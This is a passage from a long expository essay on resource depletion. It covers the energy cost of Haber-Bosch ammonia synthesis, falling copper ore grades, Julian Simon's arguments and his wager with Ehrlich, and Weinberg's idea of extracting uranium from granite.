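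### Haber's synthesis and the plant at Oppau

The process that displaced Chilean nitrate combines nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3

*The Haber-Bosch Heritage* (Appl, 1997) gives the heat released by the reaction as 92.4 kilojoules per mole of nitrogen. This comes to 2.7 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of ammonia, about as much as burning 75 litres of diesel. At room temperature the reaction needs no work to drive it, but it is far too slow to be useful because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are very hard to pull apart.

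Heating the gases speeds up the reaction but also makes ammonia break down again. At ordinary pressure, the temperature must be well below 300 °C for even a small percentage of ammonia to form, and no catalyst of the time worked at such temperatures. High pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. Early in 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber obtained 8% ammonia at 175 times atmospheric pressure and 600 °C. He condensed the ammonia out and sent the remaining gas through the reactor again. Others had assumed a single pass, which made such yields look hopelessly low.

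Haber's catalyst was osmium, but the world had only a few kilograms of it, too little for industrial production. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch and his team tested more than 2,500 formulas and found that iron with a little alumina and potassium worked well enough to replace it. Hot hydrogen also made the steel reactors brittle, and they burst after 80 hours. Carl Bosch, who led the project, lined them with soft iron and drilled small holes in the outer shell to let the hydrogen escape. The plant at Oppau began production in September 1913, with a capacity of 30 tonnes a day.

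For its pilot experiments, BASF had used hydrogen left over from making chlorine by electrolysis. This source was too small for a factory, so at Oppau the company made hydrogen from coke and steam. After Britain's navy cut off Chilean nitrate in the First World War, BASF built a second, much larger plant on the brown coal fields of Saxony. By the spring of 1917, according to a book review in American Scientist, the two plants were making sodium nitrate in bulk from air, coal and by-product soda. Norwegian factories had meanwhile been fixing nitrogen by Crookes's electrical method, using the flow of energy from waterfalls, but they lost out to BASF's process, which used the energy stored in coal.

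### Why it takes so much energy

Nearly all the energy goes into making hydrogen, most of which is bound in water on Earth. Each mole of ammonia needs one and a half moles of hydrogen, and splitting that much water takes at least 356 kilojoules of work. Combining the hydrogen with nitrogen can return at most 16 kilojoules. The difference is 19.9 GJ per tonne of ammonia. *Current and future role of Haber–Bosch ammonia in a carbon-free energy landscape* (Smith, Hill and Torrente-Murciano, 2020) gives the same figure for making ammonia directly from water and nitrogen with electricity.

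Most plants avoid splitting water with electricity by letting a fuel do the work. In steam reforming, methane reacts with steam at 850–900 °C, and after a further step the overall result is

CH4 + 2H2O → CO2 + 4H2

Half of the hydrogen comes from the methane and half from the water, whose oxygen ends up bound to carbon. The reaction absorbs heat, so the plant burns additional methane to supply it. Coke contains hardly any hydrogen, which is one reason the early plants needed much more fuel.

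The synthesis still runs at 400–500 °C and usually at more than 100 times atmospheric pressure, and less than a fifth of the gas turns into ammonia on each pass. Keeping the reactor hot takes little energy, because the reaction supplies the heat once it has started. The high temperature uses more energy indirectly, because it makes high pressure necessary. Compression takes about 300 kilowatt-hours, or 1.1 GJ, per tonne of ammonia in the modern plants that Appl describes.

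Losses in driving the compressors can be several times larger. In a 1995 plant that Smith and colleagues analysed, the steam turbines lost 6.6 GJ per tonne, 60% of all the energy lost. An exergy analysis shows that up to 70% of the exergy destruction in such plants happens in the reformer, where the fuel's chemical energy turns into heat and then into steam. Much of the potential work is therefore lost before the steam reaches a turbine.

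### How much saving is left

Published figures for the energy use of the first ammonia plants differ widely. Nitrogen+Syngas' *The cost of ammonia production* (2023) gives over 200 GJ per tonne for the earliest Haber plants. Ammonia Industry's *Ammonia technology portfolio* puts today's use at about a quarter of the 1930 level, which implies about 110 GJ in 1930. The best early figure is probably Appl's 88 GJ, because it refers to a particular coke-based plant that BASF ran in 1940. The figure of over 200 GJ may be for the electric arc process instead, since Rayleigh's experiment works out at about 240 GJ for the nitrogen in a tonne of ammonia.

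| Plants | Energy (GJ per tonne) |
|---|---|
| BASF, coke, 1940 | 88 |
| Mid-1950s | over 60 |
| First large single-line gas plants, 1960s | about 40 |
| Best gas plants, 1990s | 28 |
| Best available technology, 2020 | 27.4–31.8 |

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), gives over 60 GJ for 1960s designs, probably because its figure refers to older types of plant than the large gas plants in the table.

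Some of this progress came from a better fuel. IFA's *Energy Efficiency and CO2 Emissions in Ammonia Production* (2009), a briefing from the fertiliser industry's international association, lists 28 GJ for the best technology using natural gas and 42 GJ for the best using coal. Better engineering therefore roughly halved the energy needed to make ammonia from coal, and switching to gas cut the remainder by a third. This partly supports Georgescu-Roegen's explanation of falling costs, since some of the engineers' success depended on a convenient store of natural gas.

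The remaining saving depends on where one puts the floor, and published floors differ because they assume different raw materials and different uses for waste heat:

| Floor (GJ per tonne) | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 18.6 | The plant loses no energy beyond what the ammonia would release if burned |
| 19.9 | Electricity turns water and nitrogen directly into ammonia |
| 21.3 | The plant makes hydrogen first and puts the heat of synthesis to no use |
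| 22.2 | Methane serves as raw material (17.7) and as fuel for the reformer (4.5) |

A plant that now uses 28 GJ could save at most 21% with conventional steam reforming, or 34% if it could reach the lowest floor. The energy needed fell by about 2.2% a year between 1940 and 1991, but the best plants have hardly improved since the 1990s. If energy use had kept falling at that rate, the best plants of 2026 would use about 13 GJ, less than the ammonia itself contains. Georgescu-Roegen's objection to extrapolating such curves was correct here.

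Ordinary plants have more room to improve. In IFA's 2008 survey, 93 plants averaged 36.6 GJ per tonne of ammonia and ranged from 27.0 to 58.2. Bringing them all to 28 would give a one-time energy saving of nearly a quarter.

All these floors also assume that the product must be ammonia, which is a fuel. Crops need its nitrogen but not its fuel value, and soil bacteria turn much of the ammonia into nitrate anyway. The minimum work of making dilute nitric acid from air and water is close to zero, so a different process could in principle fix nitrogen with far less energy than the minimums in the table. In practice, the electric arc process, which also makes nitric acid, needed several times as much energy as Haber's process. A physical floor applies to a particular task, and chemists can sometimes choose another that serves the same purpose.

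### What replaced the Chilean deposit

The switch to ammonia replaced a small store of fixed nitrogen with a much larger store of fossil fuel. By the formula for the minimum work of separation, extracting the nitrogen from air takes at least 0.05 GJ per tonne of ammonia, about a quarter of one percent of the minimum energy needed to make the ammonia. At today's rate of production, the nitrogen in the atmosphere would last some 24 million years even if none of it returned, and bacteria return it continually.

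Replacing the deposit looks less impressive in terms of exergy. Nitrate contains very little exergy, for the same reason that making nitric acid from air needs so little work. Chile's deposit was valuable because natural processes had already slowly fixed nitrogen from the air. Haber's process fixes nitrogen quickly but uses a great deal of exergy.

A resource optimist can fairly say that the shortage Crookes feared has disappeared. Engineers have made the hydrogen from coke, lignite, oil, gas and water, so no single raw material is indispensable. Ammonia production now takes roughly 7 to 8 billion GJ a year. At that rate, Georgescu-Roegen's 200 Q of recoverable fossil fuel would last more than 25,000 years if it were used for nothing else, compared with Crookes's four years for nitrate. Smil (1999) argued that without ammonia synthesis the world's population could not have grown from 1.6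 billion in 1900 to six billion.

A pessimist would reply that ammonia makers replaced a finite mined deposit with a finite supply of fuel that everyone else is also using up. The energy needed per tonne has fallen by two thirds since 1940, but output has grown from 30 tonnes a day at Oppau to more than 500,000. If gas became scarce and producers went back to coal, each tonne would again take 50% more energy. Farmers cannot substitute another element for nitrogen because plants cannot grow without it.

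The pessimist is right about what has happened so far. But to show that depletion must eventually outpace ingenuity, the pessimist would also have to show that the hydrogen has to come from fossil fuel, and the chemistry doesn't require that.

### Ammonia in 2025 and 2026

The world made about 190 million tonnes of ammonia in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*. Most countries make it from natural gas, but China, which produces about 31% of the total, relies mainly on coal. US government statistics give reserves of other minerals in tonnes, but for ammonia Brioche writes instead that atmospheric nitrogen and natural gas are adequate in all the countries listed.

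Ammonia ran short in 2026 even though there was enough gas in the ground. The Middle East accounts for about a quarter of the ammonia traded between countries, and around 70% of its exports pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war there closed. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan also make a quarter of their ammonia from the region's gas. The price of urea, the main fertiliser made from ammonia, doubled between January and May, according to the IEA's *Middle East crisis exposes vulnerabilities in global hydrogen supply chains* (2026). Plants elsewhere theoretically had enough spare capacity to replace the lost ammonia, but they could not do so profitably without cheap gas.

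Hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity would replace this store with a flow. Engineers designed ammonia plants around hydroelectric power decades ago, but cheap natural gas made them uncompetitive. Smith and colleagues estimate that the electrical route takes about 38 GJ per tonne of ammonia, about a third more than the 28 GJ that the best gas plants use. Making the hydrogen takes 35.5 GJ of this at an electrolyser efficiency of 60%. With the 75% efficiency that they expected in the medium term, the total would fall to about 31 GJ. Even at 38 GJ, a plant running on wind or solar power depletes less fuel than a gas plant using 28 GJ.

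Making all of 2025's ammonia this way would take about 2,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 230 gigawatts on average. That is about 75 times what all of Niagara could supply, but only about a fifteenth of the electricity the world now generates.

Very little of the industry has made the change. Industrial plants made and used almost 420,000 tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen in 2025, but 80% of it came from fossil fuels with carbon capture, which reduces emissions though it still uses up the fuel. If the rest had all gone into ammonia, it would have made about 0.25% of the world's supply. The wind and solar complex at Da'an, China, shipped a record single cargo of 3,750 tonnes of ammonia (Brown, 2026, *Hydrogen production milestone*), which is about as much as the world makes in ten minutes.

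A far larger plant is nearly ready at Neom in Saudi Arabia. MEED's *Construction completed on $8.5bn Neom hydrogen project* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for commercial operation, and a Thai report by Post Today (2026) puts planned output at 600 tonnes of hydrogen a day. That is enough for about 1.2 million tonnes of ammonia a year, or 0.6% of world production. By the IEA's figures, projects with firm investment could add enough hydrogen for roughly another 4 million tonnes of ammonia by 2030, including some hydrogen made from fossil fuel with carbon capture.

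The main obstacle to making ammonia with renewable power is cost. In 2023, when ammonia sold for $500–550 a tonne, Nitrogen+Syngas cited estimates of $720–900 a tonne for production at good sites. The IEA expects renewable hydrogen to become competitive in China by 2030 but to remain more expensive than hydrogen from fossil fuels in most other places in the near term.

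## Copper: poorer ores and Simon's case for unlimited resources

Ammonia makers could do without Chile's nitrate because the air contains plenty of nitrogen. Copper miners have found no such alternative, so they have kept digging as their ore has become poorer. Magdalena, Torrubia and Valero (2025), in *Assessing the role of renewable energy*, put the average ore grade at about 3% copper in 1900 and around 0.5% now. Producing a kilogram of copper therefore takes at least 200 kilograms of ore, up from 33 in 1900.

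One would expect the metal to have become much more expensive. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016), in *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs*, trace the US price after inflation:

| Year | Copper price (2013 dollars per tonne) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 |
| Early 1920s | 4,200 |
| Mid-1970s | 6,800 |
| 1999 | 2,350 |
| 2011 | 9,270 |
| 2015 | 6,000 |

In December 2025 copper passed $12,000 a tonne in London for the first time. That is about $8,600 in 2013 dollars, close to the price in 1900. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes a year, up from half a million in 1900. Julian Simon based his case for unlimited resources on long price records of this kind.

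### Simon's argument

Simon asked why people worry about running out of copper but not about running out of Hula-Hoops. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the opening chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2*, he gave the usual answer that miners take the richest and most accessible ore first, so each further tonne should cost more. He accepted this reasoning but pointed out that the cost had fallen. Since 1800, an hour's work in the United States had bought more and more copper.

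For Simon, this settled whether copper was getting scarcer, because he defined scarcity by price. He argued that supplies never run out completely, since people hoard a dwindling material and its price rises long before the last of it is gone. Consumers care how much they must give up to get a material, which is best measured by its price relative to wages.

Simon contrasted two ways of forecasting. An engineer estimates how much copper is in the ground and subtracts each year's expected use. An economist extends the past trend in cost unless there is good reason to think conditions have changed. Simon preferred the economist's method, just as a gambler would rather know a horse's past results than have a vet inspect its bones. The move to poorer ores had raised the cost of copper, but new technology had more than made up for it. Since technology seemed to be speeding up, he expected costs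 to keep falling, though he admitted that any such prediction is a leap of faith.

In *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, Simon also explained why he thought reserves don't run down, comparing them to a shop's inventory, which grows when sales grow. The world's 980 million tonnes of copper reserves would last about 43 years at the present rate of mining. Copper needn't run out then, just as a shop with six weeks' stock needn't close in six weeks, because companies stop looking for ore once they have enough to plan with. In his view, people make new supplies of copper just as they make paper clips, by using time, capital and raw materials.

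Until the 1970s, copper mines dumped rock that was too poor to smelt. Then companies learned to trickle acid through heaps of it, draw the copper out of the liquid with an organic solvent and plate it onto electrodes, so some of their waste dumps became ore.

Simon then argued that people want copper only for the services it provides, such as carrying current or messages, and that other things may provide these too. His example was a floppy disk with a word-processing program on it, which sold for $450 and contained about a cent's worth of petroleum and sand. He also cited figures showing that farming, mining and the other extractive industries had shrunk from nearly half of US national product in 1890 to 3.7% in 1988. However, something that takes up a small share of spending can still be indispensable, as tap water is to households.

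These pieces form a theory of progress, which Simon set out for physicists in *Resources and Population* (1996). More people with higher incomes want more copper, so the price rises, which leads people to look for new deposits, methods and substitutes. Most of these people fail, but a few succeed, and their discoveries leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened.

### Services and atoms

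Simon refused to concede that resources are finite, even when friends told him he would be more credible if he did. In the Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite*, he compared the services that copper can provide to the points in a one-inch line, which nobody can count. He added that the number of copper atoms in the Earth's crust is not a useful economic definition of copper.

Herman Daly, reviewing the first edition of Simon's book, thought this was nonsense. He argued that seven gallons of oil are still finite after someone pours them into the sea, even though nobody can measure them there. McDonagh, in *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource*, answers that Daly missed the distinction between a physical resource, which people can weigh, and an economic one, which depends on what they can do with it. On this view, stone has unlimited uses even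 if the number of stones is finite.

Daly was right that an inch contains infinitely many points but is still only an inch long, so being uncountable doesn't make something unlimited. But McDonagh identifies the version of Simon's claim that is worth debating, which is that a finite number of copper atoms sets no known limit on the value people can get from them. Georgescu-Roegen's argument doesn't rule this out, because he never derived a ceiling on the value of each unit of exergy. The claim doesn't show that value will keep growing, or that miners will always find more ore.

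Simon sometimes made claims about the atoms themselves. In *Resources and Population* he told physicists that they could turn other elements into copper and that only the cost prevented it. This is true, but the cost would be very high. An atom of nickel-62 that absorbs a neutron becomes nickel-63, which decays into copper with a half-life of about a century. A nuclear reactor has roughly one neutron to spare for each atom of uranium it splits, so making one kilogram of copper would require splitting nearly four kilograms of uranium-235. The process would also use up nickel, which usually costs more than copper. Simon thought that falling prices made transmutation unnecessary for the foreseeable future.

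Simon treated the second law similarly, arguing that it is meaningful only within a boundary and that any sensible boundary around human affairs includes the Sun. This is a good answer for energy but not for copper, which the Sun doesn't supply. In *The Grand Theory* he added that cosmic dust and asteroids also reach the Earth. Even if 40,000 tonnes of dust fell each year with the copper content of primitive meteorites, it would contain only about five tonnes of copper, which the world's mines produce in seven seconds.

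### The wager with Ehrlich

Simon offered to bet on his theory, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, accepted in 1980. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) recounts the terms. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth of each metal on 29 September 1980. If the $1,000 basket had risen in value after inflation ten years later, Simon would pay the group the difference. If it had fallen, the group would pay him.

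During the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket had lost 58% of its real value.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested whether Simon had merely chosen a good decade. They repeated the bet with inflation-adjusted US Geological Survey prices for the same five metals, using every starting year from 1900 that the data allowed. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year bets and 59% of the 83 twenty-five-year bets. The decade from 1980 was among the fifteen worst for him.

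This shows that Simon was lucky, but it is weak evidence for Ehrlich, because the 98 periods overlap heavily and a century contains only ten separate decades. In an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite, McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won five of ten such decades, as well as the century as a whole. Ehrlich's average gain was 10.5% in the ten-year bets, or about 1% a year, and 13.8% in the twenty-five-year bets, or about half a percent a year. Over the century, the basket's price neither rose steadily, as Ehrlich expected, nor fell steadily, as Simon expected.

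The result also depends heavily on the end date. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the metals if the bet had run until 2011. But prices were at a peak in 2011 and a trough in 1999, so either side can win by choosing the right year. A broader index of US mineral prices, cited by the online economics library Econlib, fell from 185 in 1905 to 100 in 2000.

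The outcome of the bet also depends on what metal prices are compared with. The wager and the re-runs by Kiel and colleagues used consumer prices, but Simon thought wages were the more important comparison. If wages rise 2% a year faster than consumer prices, a metal whose real price never changes becomes 18% cheaper relative to wages in ten years. Simon would therefore win many more decades if metal prices were compared with wages. However, part of that gain would come from workers becoming more productive in general, including in jobs unrelated to copper.

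*Better lucky than good* treats the wager as a short sale, in which Simon sold Ehrlich a portfolio of metals, hoping it would lose value. Ehrlich's group could therefore lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets, according to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, and Simon refused them all because he thought they didn't measure human well-being. He had a standing offer to bet a week's or a month's pay that any measure of material welfare would improve, with the other person choosing the country and the year.

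### What a price can reveal

A metal's price depends on more than how much remains in the ground. Tin's price fell in the 1980s largely because the International Tin Council, a body of governments that had been propping it up, ran out of money in 1985. Kiel and colleagues also list recessions, wars, speculation and changes in demand as influences on price.

In 1976 the scientist Earl Cook forecast that the price of mercury would keep rising, based on a recent increase and the idea that the supply was finite. The price fell instead, and Simon made this his chief example of how physical reasoning fails. But mercury is poisonous, and governments and manufacturers were removing it from paints, batteries and factories. A price can fall because people want less of something, so the drop is little evidence of how easily they could get more mercury.

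Simon thought that today's price also reflects expected future scarcity. If traders expected copper to become much more expensive, they would buy it now and store it, which would raise the price at once. This works over a few years. But if everyone knew that copper would cost ten times as much in a century, anyone who bought and stored it would earn only 2.3% a year, before paying for the warehouse. An investor who could get 5% elsewhere would pay only about 8% of today's price for copper to be delivered in a hundred years. So even traders who knew the future price would leave today's price almost unchanged, and real traders don't know what copper will cost in a hundred years.

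Georgescu-Roegen's explanation of falling costs implied that they should rise once miners had used up the rich ores. Since 1900 the grade of copper ore has fallen to a sixth of what it was, but the real price is about the same. Better methods have therefore roughly cancelled the effect of depletion so far. Flotation and larger mines helped to halve the price by the early 1920s, and the energy needed for smelting has fallen by a factor of 30 since 1900. Cheap energy probably helped too, as Georgescu-Roegen would have said. We can't tell from past prices how much further better methods can offset depletion, but the physics of ore can help.

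### Why poor ore takes so much energy

The formula for the minimum work of separation gives 0.25 megajoules (MJ) for extracting a kilogram of copper at 25 °C from a mixture with a copper mole fraction of 0.005. At a mole fraction of 0.00005, roughly that of ordinary rock, the minimum is 0.43 MJ. (A mole of quartz weighs nearly as much as a mole of copper, so mole fractions here are close to grades by weight.) Diluting the copper a hundredfold thus raises the minimum by only about 70%. If extraction actually took so little energy, ordinary rock could replace copper mines as a source of the metal.

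Real mines use far more energy. Koppelaar and Koppelaar collected data from 28 mining operations from 2003 to 2015 and fitted equations relating energy use to ore grade and mine depth. For surface mines 300 metres deep, their best equation gives 52 MJ per kilogram of copper at a grade of 0.5%, 95 MJ at 0.4% and 255 MJ at 0.3%. These figures cover only the steps up to a concentrate of about 30% copper. Smelting, refining and transport add about 18 MJ per kilogram.

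When ore contains 0.5% copper, mines use about 200 times the minimum work of separation, because they have to move and grind all the rock around the copper. Lifting 200 kilograms of this ore 300 metres takes 0.6 MJ, more than twice the minimum for separating the copper from it, and the trucks that carry the ore are heavy too. Most surface mines must also remove a great deal of waste rock to reach the ore.

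Then the plant has to grind the ore to powder. The copper minerals sit in the rock as small grains, and flotation works only when grinding has freed them. Workers mix the powder with water and chemicals that make the copper minerals repel water, so that these stick to rising air bubbles while the rest sinks. The metallurgist John Marsden broke down the energy use of eight mines by step, and Koppelaar and Koppelaar reproduce the results:

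| Energy (MJ per kg of copper) | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grinding | 6.4–10.6 | 11.9–21.1 | 23.9–42.2 |
| Flotation, regrinding and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Total | 15.6–19.8 | 31.5–40.7 | 63.0–81.3 |

When the ore grade halves, every step takes about twice as much energy per tonne of copper, because the plant handles twice as much ore and the energy per tonne of ore hardly changes.

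Very little of the grinding energy is physically necessary. Breaking rock creates new surface, and *Thermodynamic Rarity and the Loss of Mineral Wealth* (Valero and Valero, 2015) gives the minimum work as proportional to the mineral's surface energy and inversely proportional to the final particle size. With a typical surface energy of one joule per square metre, the minimum for grinding rock to a tenth of a millimetre is roughly 20 joules per kilogram. For 200 kilograms that is 0.004 MJ, while mills actually use 12 to 21 MJ. Rough surfaces would raise the minimum several times, but nearly all the energy would still end up as heat in the mill.

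This leaves Simon's inventors far more room for improvement in copper than in ammonia, where the best plants already use only about one and a half times the physical minimum energy. But mills have always been wasteful, and a large gap between practice and the minimum doesn't mean that anybody knows how to close it.

### How steep is the curve?

Koppelaar and Koppelaar describe grades below 0.5% as a "biophysical barrier" under present technology, because energy use in their equation rises so steeply there. If they are right, the average copper mine has already reached it. Their equation for surface mines is

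ln E = 1.463 + 0.000374 D + 0.0119/G

where E is the energy in MJ per kilogram of copper, D is the depth in metres and G is the grade as a fraction, so that 0.5% is 0.005. Because the grade appears as 1/G inside a logarithm, energy use grows exponentially with the amount of ore per kilogram of copper, whereas in Marsden's figures it grows in proportion. Magdalena and colleagues use a much gentler rule, which other researchers derived from mine data, in which energy is proportional to the grade raised to the power −0.529.

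The table compares these rules. For the proportional and gentle ones, it starts from the same 52 MJ at a grade of 0.5%.

| Grade | Koppelaar and Koppelaar | Proportional to ore | Magdalena and colleagues | Minimum work of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0.25 |
| 0.4% | 95 | 65 | 59 | 0.25 |
| 0.3% | 255 | 87 | 68 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 711,000 | 260 | 122 | 0.31 |

The exponential curve can't be right at low grades. A tonne of 0.1% ore contains one kilogram of copper, and the equation implies that processing it takes the energy released by burning 17 tonnes of oil, which is far more than anything a mine does to rock requires.

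Even the figures for 0.4% and 0.3% are doubtful. The equation for surface mines rests on 37 data points and explains 63% of their variation (on a logarithmic scale). The highest energy use among them was 86.9 MJ per kilogram, so both the 95 and the 255 lie above anything the researchers observed at a surface mine. They chose the logarithmic form because the errors of the simple linear equation didn't follow a normal distribution. Energy use also differed greatly among three of the poorest mines, all with grades near 0.5%. El Salvador in Chile, 150 metres deep, used 47 MJ per kilogram, while Bingham Canyon in Utah, at 900 metres, used 81 and Palabora in South Africa, at 1,200 metres, used 93.

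The gentle rule may err in the other direction. Companies mine very poor ore only where other conditions are favourable, such as soft rock, a shallow deposit or room for enormous machines. Comparing existing mines therefore makes low-grade ore look less costly to mine than it would be at an average site. For ore of the same kind, proportionality is the most reasonable guide because it follows from the quantity of rock.

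For mines that only leach their ore with acid, Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant effect of grade on energy use. Surface mines of this type used an average of 14.5 MJ per kilogram to get the copper into solution. But the study left out the energy needed to make the acid and other supplies. Norgate and Jahanshahi included it and calculated 103 MJ per kilogram for heap leaching at a grade of 1% and 179 at 0.5%. Leaching also works only on some minerals, and chalcopyrite, the most common copper mineral, dissolves very slowly.

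Over the next few decades, poorer ore therefore looks affordable. Koppelaar and Koppelaar estimate that copper production took about 0.15% of the world's energy, so even tripling that would add only about 0.3% to world energy use. They also calculate that tripling the energy cost would raise the price of electric cable by 4–12%. This is probably too low, because they assumed a copper price of $3.10 a kilogram, about half the price they give elsewhere in the same paper. Correcting it roughly doubles the increase, to between 8% and 24%, which would be a burden for power companies but is unlikely to stop electrification.

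### Skinner's barrier and ordinary rock

According to the assessment that Flanagan cites, identified and undiscovered deposits of the kind mined today contain about 5 billion tonnes of copper. That would last about 217 years at today's rate of mining. But production grew by about 3.2% a year from 1900 to 2015, and if that growth continued, the copper would last about 65 years.

Simon would have objected to the 5 billion. In the 1990s he cited a Geological Survey rule of thumb that people could ultimately recover 0.01% of the metal in the top kilometre of the crust, and predicted that the estimate would grow. He was right, since for copper under dry land the rule gives only about 2 billion tonnes. That top kilometre contains around 20 trillion tonnes, enough for some 870,000 years at the present rate, but nearly all of it is in ordinary rock.

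In 1976 the American geologist Brian Skinner explained why copper ore and ordinary rock differ in more than grade. In ore, copper forms minerals of its own, such as chalcopyrite, and a mill can free their grains and float them off. Below a grade of very roughly 0.1%, most of the copper is present as single atoms that replace iron or magnesium inside common silicates such as biotite, a dark mica. Grinding can't free these atoms, so a plant has to break down the silicate itself with heat or strong chemicals, and most of what it breaks down is not copper. Skinner called this the mineralogical barrier.

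He also suspected that there isn't much rock between the two kinds. If geologists plotted all the copper in the crust by grade, they might find a small hump of ore and an enormous hump of ordinary rock, with little in the valley between. This is unproven, but it matters because Simon assumed that a small rise in price makes much more ore worth mining. That has been true on the slope of the small hump, but it would stop being true in the valley, where moving to lower grades would add little copper.

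Even without Skinner's barrier, extracting copper from ordinary rock would take vast amounts of rock and energy. At 50 parts per million, one kilogram of copper takes 20 tonnes of rock. If energy use rose only in proportion to the rock processed, it would go from 52 MJ per kilogram of copper at a grade of 0.5% to 5,200 MJ. Supplying 23 million tonnes of copper a year would then take about 120 billion gigajoules, around a fifth of the world's present energy use. Miners would dig up and grind some 170 cubic kilometres of rock every year. With electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy alone would cost about $43 per kilogram of copper, several times the record price of December 2025.

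Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues (2019), in *The energy needed to concentrate minerals from common rocks*, modelled the task with software for designing mineral plants, assuming the best equipment now in use. They found that it would take about ten times as much energy as an earlier theoretical estimate. Valero and Valero had used such estimates to value rich deposits by the exergy people save because geological processes have already concentrated the metal. By this measure, miners use up something valuable even though all the copper remains on Earth.

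Copper atoms won't run out, and Simon was right that counting them is pointless. Miners are depleting the small fraction of copper that forms its own minerals in rich deposits. Ingenuity has made this supply last much longer than most pessimists expected. If it does run out, people will have to find a cheap way to extract copper from silicates, or other ways to do what copper is used for.

### Aluminium and glass

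Aluminium is the obvious substitute for copper. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and is more than a thousand times as common as copper. *The Limits to Growth* estimated that aluminium supplies would last at most 49 years, because it counted only known reserves of high-grade bauxite. Simon pointed out that lower-grade ores are far more plentiful.

An aluminium wire conducts about 61% as well as a copper wire of the same thickness. An aluminium cable therefore needs a cross-section 64% larger to carry the same current with the same losses, but it weighs only half as much. The lower weight suits overhead power lines, most of which already use aluminium. Smelting half a kilogram of aluminium takes about 25 MJ of electricity, and preparing the raw material takes perhaps another 10 MJ. Mining and refining the kilogram of copper it replaces takes roughly 70 MJ if the ore is 0.5% copper.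 Georgescu-Roegen replies that aluminium also comes from the ground, which is true but a weak objection here, because the stock of aluminium is so much larger and producing the substitute takes no more energy.

Because of the extra thickness, a motor wound with aluminium has to be larger than a copper one of the same power and efficiency, which is a serious drawback where space is short, as in a car or a pump. Aluminium also forms an oxide layer that conducts badly, and it slowly deforms under pressure, so screwed connections can loosen and overheat. Builders in the United States put aluminium wiring into many houses in the 1960s and early 1970s, and some of the connections caught fire. Better alloys and connectors have reduced the danger, at some cost.

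Glass fibre is a better example of what Simon meant by services. Telephone companies once sent calls as electrical signals through pairs of copper wires. A fibre carries them as pulses of light, and a single strand thinner than a millimetre can replace thousands of pairs. Its main ingredient is silica, the most common compound in the crust. Engineers found another way to send a message, rather than more copper or a similar metal, and McDonagh says nobody could have predicted that from a count of the copper in the ground.

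But fibre can't deliver useful amounts of power. An old telephone worked during a power cut because the copper line carried its current as well as the call, while a fibre connection needs electricity at both ends. Networks have also become much larger since fibre replaced copper in them, and their equipment needs power cables, transformers and cooling. Substitution has therefore removed some uses of copper without reducing the total. Production has risen by about 4 million tonnes since 2015, when it was 18.7 million.

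Some of Simon's other examples replaced one scarce material with another. In the Cato article he noted that car makers could use palladium instead of platinum to clean exhaust gases. Palladium is about as rare as platinum and comes largely from the same mines. Car makers bought so much of it that it cost more than platinum from 2018 to 2023, and some switched back.

Substitution works best when the replacement is abundant and does the same job by different means. Simon relied here on H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg, who argued that a society could live almost as well on glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium, which are plentiful or renewable. They made exceptions for phosphorus, fossil fuels and some trace elements that farming needs. They didn't consider copper essential, but extracting aluminium and magnesium takes a lot of energy, and they concluded that living standards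 would depend mainly on the cost of energy.

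## Uranium from seawater and breeder reactors

If living standards depend mainly on the cost of energy, as Goeller and Weinberg concluded, a society with enough cheap energy could treat almost any rock as ore. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the rock could also supply the energy. Granite contains traces of uranium and thorium, and the sea contains billions of tonnes of uranium. This optimistic claim about finite stores relies on measured quantities of these metals rather than on price trends.

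### Burning the rocks

Weinberg (1959), in *Energy as an ultimate raw material*, imagined a world that had used up its rich ores and fossil fuels. Its seven billion people would have only the sea, the air, the sun and rock of average composition. Following the geochemist Harrison Brown, Weinberg estimated that getting metals from poor rock, fresh water from the sea and liquid fuel from limestone would take the energy equivalent of ten tons of coal per person per year. Nuclear reactors would supply almost two thirds of this. The total is about three times the energy the world uses today. Extracting all of today's copper from ordinary rock would take only about 6% of that total.

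Brown and a colleague, L. T. Silver, had estimated that about 3 grams of uranium and thorium would wash fairly easily out of a ton of granite. Splitting every atom of those 3 grams in reactors would release as much heat as burning 10 tons of coal. Quarrying, crushing and leaching the ton of granite would take only as much energy as burning 25 to 50 pounds of coal. The fuel would therefore have an EROI of between 400 and 800, not counting the energy needed to build the reactors.

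But the reactors of 1959 ran mainly on uranium-235, a scarce form of uranium. Weinberg calculated that burning only uranium-235 would yield a three-hundredth as much energy from the granite. The EROI would then fall to between 1.3 and 2.7, barely enough to justify mining the granite. Whether granite is a fuel therefore depends on the reactor. In Georgescu-Roegen's terms, a better reactor would turn available energy into accessible energy.

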